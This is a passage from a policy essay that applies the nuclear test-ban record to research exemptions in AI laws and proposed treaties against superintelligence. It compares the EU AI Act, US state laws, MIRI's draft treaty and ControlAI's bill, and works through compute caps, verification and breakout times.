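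The effect on later negotiations is the easiest to miss because it appears only after the vote. One way to look for it is to ask who would lose money or work under a stricter ban. The test crews in Nevada would have lost both under a complete ban in 1973, while seismologists would have had more work. A negotiator who has to fund something can try to favour work that would continue under a wider ban and set an end date for work that would not. Kennedy's letter came close to this by promising underground tests only until a wider treaty became possible, but it set no date, and the tests continued for another 29 years.

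## Applying the record to research exemptions in AI laws and treaty proposals

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) usually exempt research. Campaigners who want to halt the most powerful AI would restrict some research, because they think the danger could begin in the laboratory. In both cases, someone has to decide which work may continue, as American officials did for nuclear experiments before the CTBT.

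Developers train a modern AI model by running large amounts of data through specialised chips, which adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well. They measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. The campaigners mainly target artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than humans at every mental task. It does not exist yet, and they fear that nobody could control it.

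### What AI laws leave alone

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has two research exemptions. According to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, the first excludes AI systems and models, and their output, if they are developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The second, which the law firm Hannes Snellman also reproduces, covers research, testing and development on any AI system before it reaches the market or goes into service. The reason, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25*, is that the law should "respect freedom of science" and not undermine research. The Act also excludes AI for military and national security purposes, as INNOQ's *Article 2* notes.

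A company that uses a new model internally has arguably put it into service, so the Act may apply before the company sells anything. But the company could claim the scientific exemption for as long as it uses the model only for AI research. The exemptions make sense for a law that mainly protects people from faulty or unfair products, though they are poorly suited to a danger that could arise before there is a product.

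The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in 2024. The European Commission (2025) says the convention excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This design is better in one respect, because the exemption depends on an experiment's possible effects as well as the system's stage of development. The convention also excludes national defence and national security, though governments must still respect human rights law in their security work.

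American states have relied more on size thresholds. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Few university laboratories would come near either figure, so universities hardly need an exemption. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, did exempt accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research.

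None of these laws is meant to stop anyone from building a more capable model, so their research exemptions do little to weaken them. In a treaty against superintelligence, the same wording would permit much of what the treaty was supposed to prevent.

### What the proposals to halt superintelligence would allow

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition, and a technical body would run the agreement day to day. Either country could veto the body's decisions.

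| Activity | Treatment in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Free |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only listed techniques |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, unless the technical body makes an exception |
| Further training of models older than the treaty | Banned above 10²³ operations |
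| Running existing models | Allowed on monitored chips |
| Owning up to 16 leading AI chips of 2025 (Nvidia's H100) | Allowed without monitoring |
| Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery | "Permitted and encouraged" |
| Research on better general training methods or more efficient AI chips | Either monitored or banned, as the technical body decides |

The draft's cap on training is strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as many operations as the draft would allow.

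However, the draft would let the technical body authorise training runs above the cap for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director considers safe. It sets no upper limit for these runs. The American and Chinese vetoes are a real check, but the two governments could grant themselves an exception if both wanted one.

The draft also makes allowances for armed forces. Foreign inspectors would have less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated checks. Scher and colleagues admit other countries might find this unfair. Still, the draft covers military computing, which the EU left out of its AI Act.

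Another version of the treaty accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders. Article VIII of that version restricts, among other subjects, all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning, the approach behind today's models. The November 2025 draft restricts such work only if it would "materially advance toward" superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. Scientists would find this narrower restriction easier to accept, but someone would have to judge which advances are material.

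*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaigning nonprofit ControlAI, instead sorts work mainly by what a system can do, so a developer's good intentions would not change the result. Its first phase consists of laws and institutions meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, and one condition of that phase is that no AI may improve other AIs. In a policy brief, ControlAI proposes that regulators license companies whose models exceed certain levels of computing and general intelligence, and ban capabilities such as autonomous self-improvement. Smaller and less general systems would presumably not need a licence.

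ControlAI applied the same thinking in its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a British bill it wrote with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. Under the bill, anyone who intentionally works to develop superintelligence could go to prison for life. It would be no defence that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes" or was meant to do good. The offences would bind the Crown, so they would apply to government bodies too.

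The bill also bans automated AI research, where an AI system largely sets the aims or methods of work on other AI systems. The ban applies only if no person has specified or approved those aims and methods before each important stage. A researcher could therefore give an AI agent much of the work and still comply by signing off on each stage. It is unclear how carefully the researcher would have to read before signing, and the ban's effect would depend heavily on that. The definition includes research on how to evaluate AI systems, so the ban would also cover some safety work.

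The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support it but was considering narrower measures. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this kind rarely become law.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. The sponsors mention no research exemption in their summary (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). They define superintelligence partly as AI that matches human performance "across a broad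 range of domains or tasks", a much lower bar than MIRI's. Companies would surely argue about whether that definition covered models they already sell.

Other proposals would leave more room for development. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), companies in several countries would keep building larger models, slowly and in the open. In *Keep The Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre argues that people can get almost everything they want from "Tool AI". The safest kinds include autonomous systems that do only one thing, such as bidding in auctions, and capable systems that are narrow and easy to control.

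### How the proposals use the nuclear record

MIRI has made the comparison with nuclear treaties in several places. Its *Summary* (2026) describes the race towards superintelligence as the kind of coordination problem governments have solved before, and cites nuclear non-proliferation agreements. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, also drew on arms control, but acknowledged that harmless AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work.

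The November draft lists precedents for each of its articles. Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton limit of 1974 to support a numerical cap on training. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because they were hard to detect, and Scher and colleagues compare this with bringing small groups of chips under control later than large ones.

They caution that a precedent shows only that a measure is feasible, not that it would work for AI. Most of their precedents come from treaty texts. The promises governments made at home to get treaties ratified offer separate lessons, which an American president would need because the draft asks for much more than the CTBT did.

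### Matching the safeguards

Anyone designing such promises should first ask whose objections would sway the pivotal senator. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs' objections mattered most. For an AI treaty, the most influential objectors might include the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the heads of the AI companies and well-known safety researchers.

Some company leaders have already sounded open to a pause or slowdown. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies would pause too. A month later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took much the same position and strongly favoured an attempt to slow down, provided other countries joined in, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. It would be unwise to count on either man's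 support, since the Joint Chiefs supported a limited test ban in 1962 but stopped doing so when a real one came into prospect.

The table matches each nuclear safeguard with a possible promise about AI.

| Nuclear safeguard | AI counterpart | Who might demand it | What it could win | How it could undo the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tests, later stockpile stewardship | Licensed safety research on existing models | Safety researchers and AI companies | Expert testimony that the science can continue | Safety projects also make models more capable |
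| Funded laboratories | Public money for research teams | Universities, companies, senators from states with many AI jobs | Support from people who would otherwise lose their work | The teams stay ready to build what the treaty bans |
| Test readiness | Chips and plans for resuming large training runs | Defense Department | Votes of senators who fear a sudden Chinese lead | A country could break the cap before others react |
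| Monitoring | Research on tracking chips and checking their use | Senators who doubt that anyone can verify the treaty | Evidence that large-scale cheating would show | Very little, though inspections may expose secrets |
| Intelligence | Regular reports on foreign AI programmes | Intelligence committees | Confidence about small or hidden projects | Secret accusations become a pretext for leaving |
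| Withdrawal if warheads fail | A yearly certification, with stated grounds for leaving | Senators who dislike a permanent treaty | Political cover for a yes vote | One departure sets off a race |

A safeguard permitting research would be the hardest to write and probably the most valuable. Scher and colleagues would lift the halt only when researchers could show, among other things, years of success at alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. A treaty that stopped alignment research could never end on those terms. The test ban did not need to permit research for this reason, because nobody planned to lift it once stockpile stewardship succeeded.

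Hazel O'Leary's 1993 review of the 15 proposed nuclear tests suggests that policing a research exemption for AI would also require a short list of permitted purposes and someone outside the laboratories to read every application.

Funding the researchers may be affordable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. If a government funded 5,000 posts at an illustrative $1 million each per year, it would spend $5 billion a year, close to the annual average that Congress gave the nuclear weapons programme from 1996 to 2008, before adjusting for inflation.

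The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, paid Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills abroad. It would be a better model for AI policy than stockpile stewardship, which kept weapons designers working on weapons. To meet the test for concessions that the nuclear record suggests, the government should favour jobs that could continue under a stricter ban, such as research on detecting secret training runs.

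Monitoring research passes that test easily, and much of it remains to be done. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They cite an estimate that tamper-resistant controls built into chips would take two to five years to develop. A president could start funding this work before any treaty existed.

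Better intelligence would have to make up for a weakness in the draft treaty. A surprise inspection needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which at first would consist of only the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. A skeptical senator would notice this. American agencies could collect evidence by their own means, but after the dispute over China's alleged 2020 nuclear test, a useful safeguard would also require them to prepare a version of that evidence they could publish.

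A promise to withdraw would be worth much less than it was for the CTBT. The draft copies the supreme interests clause but requires 12 months' notice, twice what the CTBT requires. During that year, the departing country would have to give up or disable all its larger groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced ones, so if the United States left, it would start the race with almost no chips. Other countries could still use force after the withdrawal to stop it from building superintelligence.

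Supporters of a halt want terms this severe because a country that could leave with its chips might start a race within days. Many senators would probably find such terms unacceptable. Henry Kissinger thought even the CTBT was too hard to leave, though it would have let the United States keep its laboratories and test site.

A domestic certification might satisfy some doubters without changing the treaty. Each year the secretary of defense and the head of national intelligence could report whether any country was close to breaking out of the treaty, and whether the permitted systems still met their own country's defence needs. As in the 1999 amendment, they would have to include dissenting views. The draft also provides for a conference every three years to review the treaty, while General Shalikashvili proposed reviewing the CTBT every ten years.

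Under the draft treaty, the technical body can change the cap on training, subject to the American and Chinese vetoes. To reassure people who fear that the treaty will become too weak, the Senate could require the president to veto any increase until Congress has had 60 days to study it. Nuclear safeguards mostly reassured people who thought a treaty went too far, but an AI package may also have to keep the votes of those who think the treaty does not go far enough.

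### Three days instead of two years

The readiness safeguard changes most when applied to AI. Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁴ operations, and a company has 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's rated speed at a common level of precision. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they would reach the cap in 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days.

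| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| 16 | About 5 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours |

Scher and colleagues give two years for 16 chips, because they assume less precise and therefore faster arithmetic.

The company with 10,000 chips could reach the AI treaty's limit roughly 250 to 380 times faster than the United States could prepare a nuclear test under its goal of 24 to 36 months. At 2025 prices, its chips would cost a little over $300 million, which many governments and large companies could afford.

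The three-day figure assumes that the chips are connected, the data and code are ready, and nothing goes wrong. Reaching the cap breaks no rule, and nobody knows how far beyond it the danger begins. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take the same chips about 290 days, giving inspectors much more time to notice it.

A nuclear test site decays without money and practice, so skeptics of a test ban asked for a promise to keep it ready. An AI data centre that runs existing models every day is already close to ready, so the Defense Department would hardly need a safeguard to keep this ability. Supporters of an AI treaty would instead want to reduce it.

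Scher and colleagues considered this problem. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to intervene. They chose to keep the chips under close monitoring instead, so that people could keep using existing AI and governments would be more likely to agree. This concession resembles the 1963 treaty's allowance for underground tests, and it may be just as necessary. They also mention switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, though their draft does not require them.

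### Where the comparison fails

An AI treaty has to prevent violations, while a test ban only has to detect them. If a company broke an AI treaty just once and built superintelligence, detecting the violation afterwards might not help, because the training run would leave the company with a model it could copy and use. A small nuclear test destroys the device and gives the cheater some knowledge, which may or may not lead to a better weapon years later.

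AI research is also more dangerous than nuclear weapons research. Scientists who study plutonium in subcritical experiments may learn to design a better bomb, but they still need a factory to build it and usually a test before they can trust it. An AI researcher who finds a much better training method can describe it in a few pages, and anyone with enough chips can use it.

Any cap on computing weakens over time because developers can train a more capable model with the same number of operations each year. A kiloton is the same today as it was in 1974, although designers did learn to make more effective weapons under the limits of their day. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations in four years' time would produce a model that takes 81 times as many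 operations today. To keep the same limit on capability, governments would have to cut the cap to about 1.2 × 10²² operations. That is barely above the level at which the draft begins to require approval, and by Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 chips could reach it in little more than a week.

This is their main argument for restricting research. If scientists stop improving the methods, the cap stays meaningful. But if an exemption let through research that improved them by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the gains would compound, and the cap would be five times looser after four years. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

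A third difference is who does the work. The American weapons laboratories had one customer, the government, which could make up for lost tests by funding other research. AI companies have investors and paying users, and a research grant would not make up for the products they could not build. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They suggest that the US government could take over chips by law and pay compensation.

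Some companies might still like a halt, because the draft would let them keep selling their existing models while making it very hard for new competitors to catch up. Senators should consider this when companies testify in favour, just as they had reason to discount the testimony of a laboratory director who asked for a bigger budget.

The hardest problem for an exemption is that safety work and capability work overlap. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also more useful for any long task. The hydronuclear experiments of 1958–61 raised the same difficulty, but the zero-yield rule limits something that instruments at a test site can measure. No instrument can show whether a new training method "materially advances" anything, so experts would have to judge, and they would often disagree.

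### The case for broad exemptions, and for narrow ones

People who favour broad exemptions can argue that AI helps with medicine and science, and that requiring researchers to ask permission for ordinary work would delay results that matter to patients now. They can also argue that lawmakers are bad at defining AI. Scher and colleagues concede that the definition in their own draft may be too wide and should not cover spellcheckers. A broad exemption limits the damage from such mistakes.

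Safety research also benefits from openness. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wants companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that training produces, so that outsiders can check their work. A treaty that kept training methods secret would make that checking harder.

Enforcement is another worry. The MIRI draft suggests that American and Chinese officials police its research ban by interviewing scientists, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but think an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of tyranny. Scientists who dislike such surveillance could become the treaty's most credible opponents, as Edward Teller was in 1963.

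One argument for narrow research exemptions is that a treaty restraining only chips will fail, gradually or perhaps suddenly, if better methods can substitute for more chips. The purpose of the research is also a poor basis for an exemption because anyone can claim a good one. A company that wanted to keep improving its models could describe nearly all of its work as safety research, and much of that description would be true. Once a government had funded thousands of people under a broad exemption, they would have strong reasons to resist narrowing it.

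Which side is right depends largely on how likely it is that research alone, without a large and visible training run, could produce something catastrophic. Those who think this very unlikely should prefer the European approach of regulating AI when it leaves the laboratory, but those who agree with MIRI cannot. Many people fall between these views and think the risk is serious but uncertain, probably including some of the senators whose votes a president would need.

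For that group, it seems best to be generous about uses and strict about methods. Governments could exempt research on specific applications almost completely, provided it stayed below a fixed size and did not produce general-purpose models. They could write the exemption for safety research as a list of permitted activities. With placeholder numbers, it might read:

> A licensed laboratory may study, test and alter AI models that existed when the treaty took effect, to find dangerous behaviour, explain it or correct it. It shall use no more than 10²³ training operations on any one model in total. An independent panel shall approve each project in advance and publish its purpose. A researcher who discovers a method that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train shall report it to the panel within seven days and shall not publish it. Each licence expires after three years.

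The limit applies to each model's total because a laboratory could otherwise split one large run into many small ones. The laboratory must justify its work again when the exemption expires, which the 1963 promises never required.

The clause has weaknesses that careful wording cannot remove. Most people qualified to sit on the panel would have worked for the companies it oversees. Researchers confined to old models might also learn little about the more capable systems that worry them most. The duty to report discoveries would gradually give the panel a secret collection of the most dangerous methods anyone had found. The panel would have to guard it against thieves, foreign spies, and even its own government if that government decided to leave the treaty.
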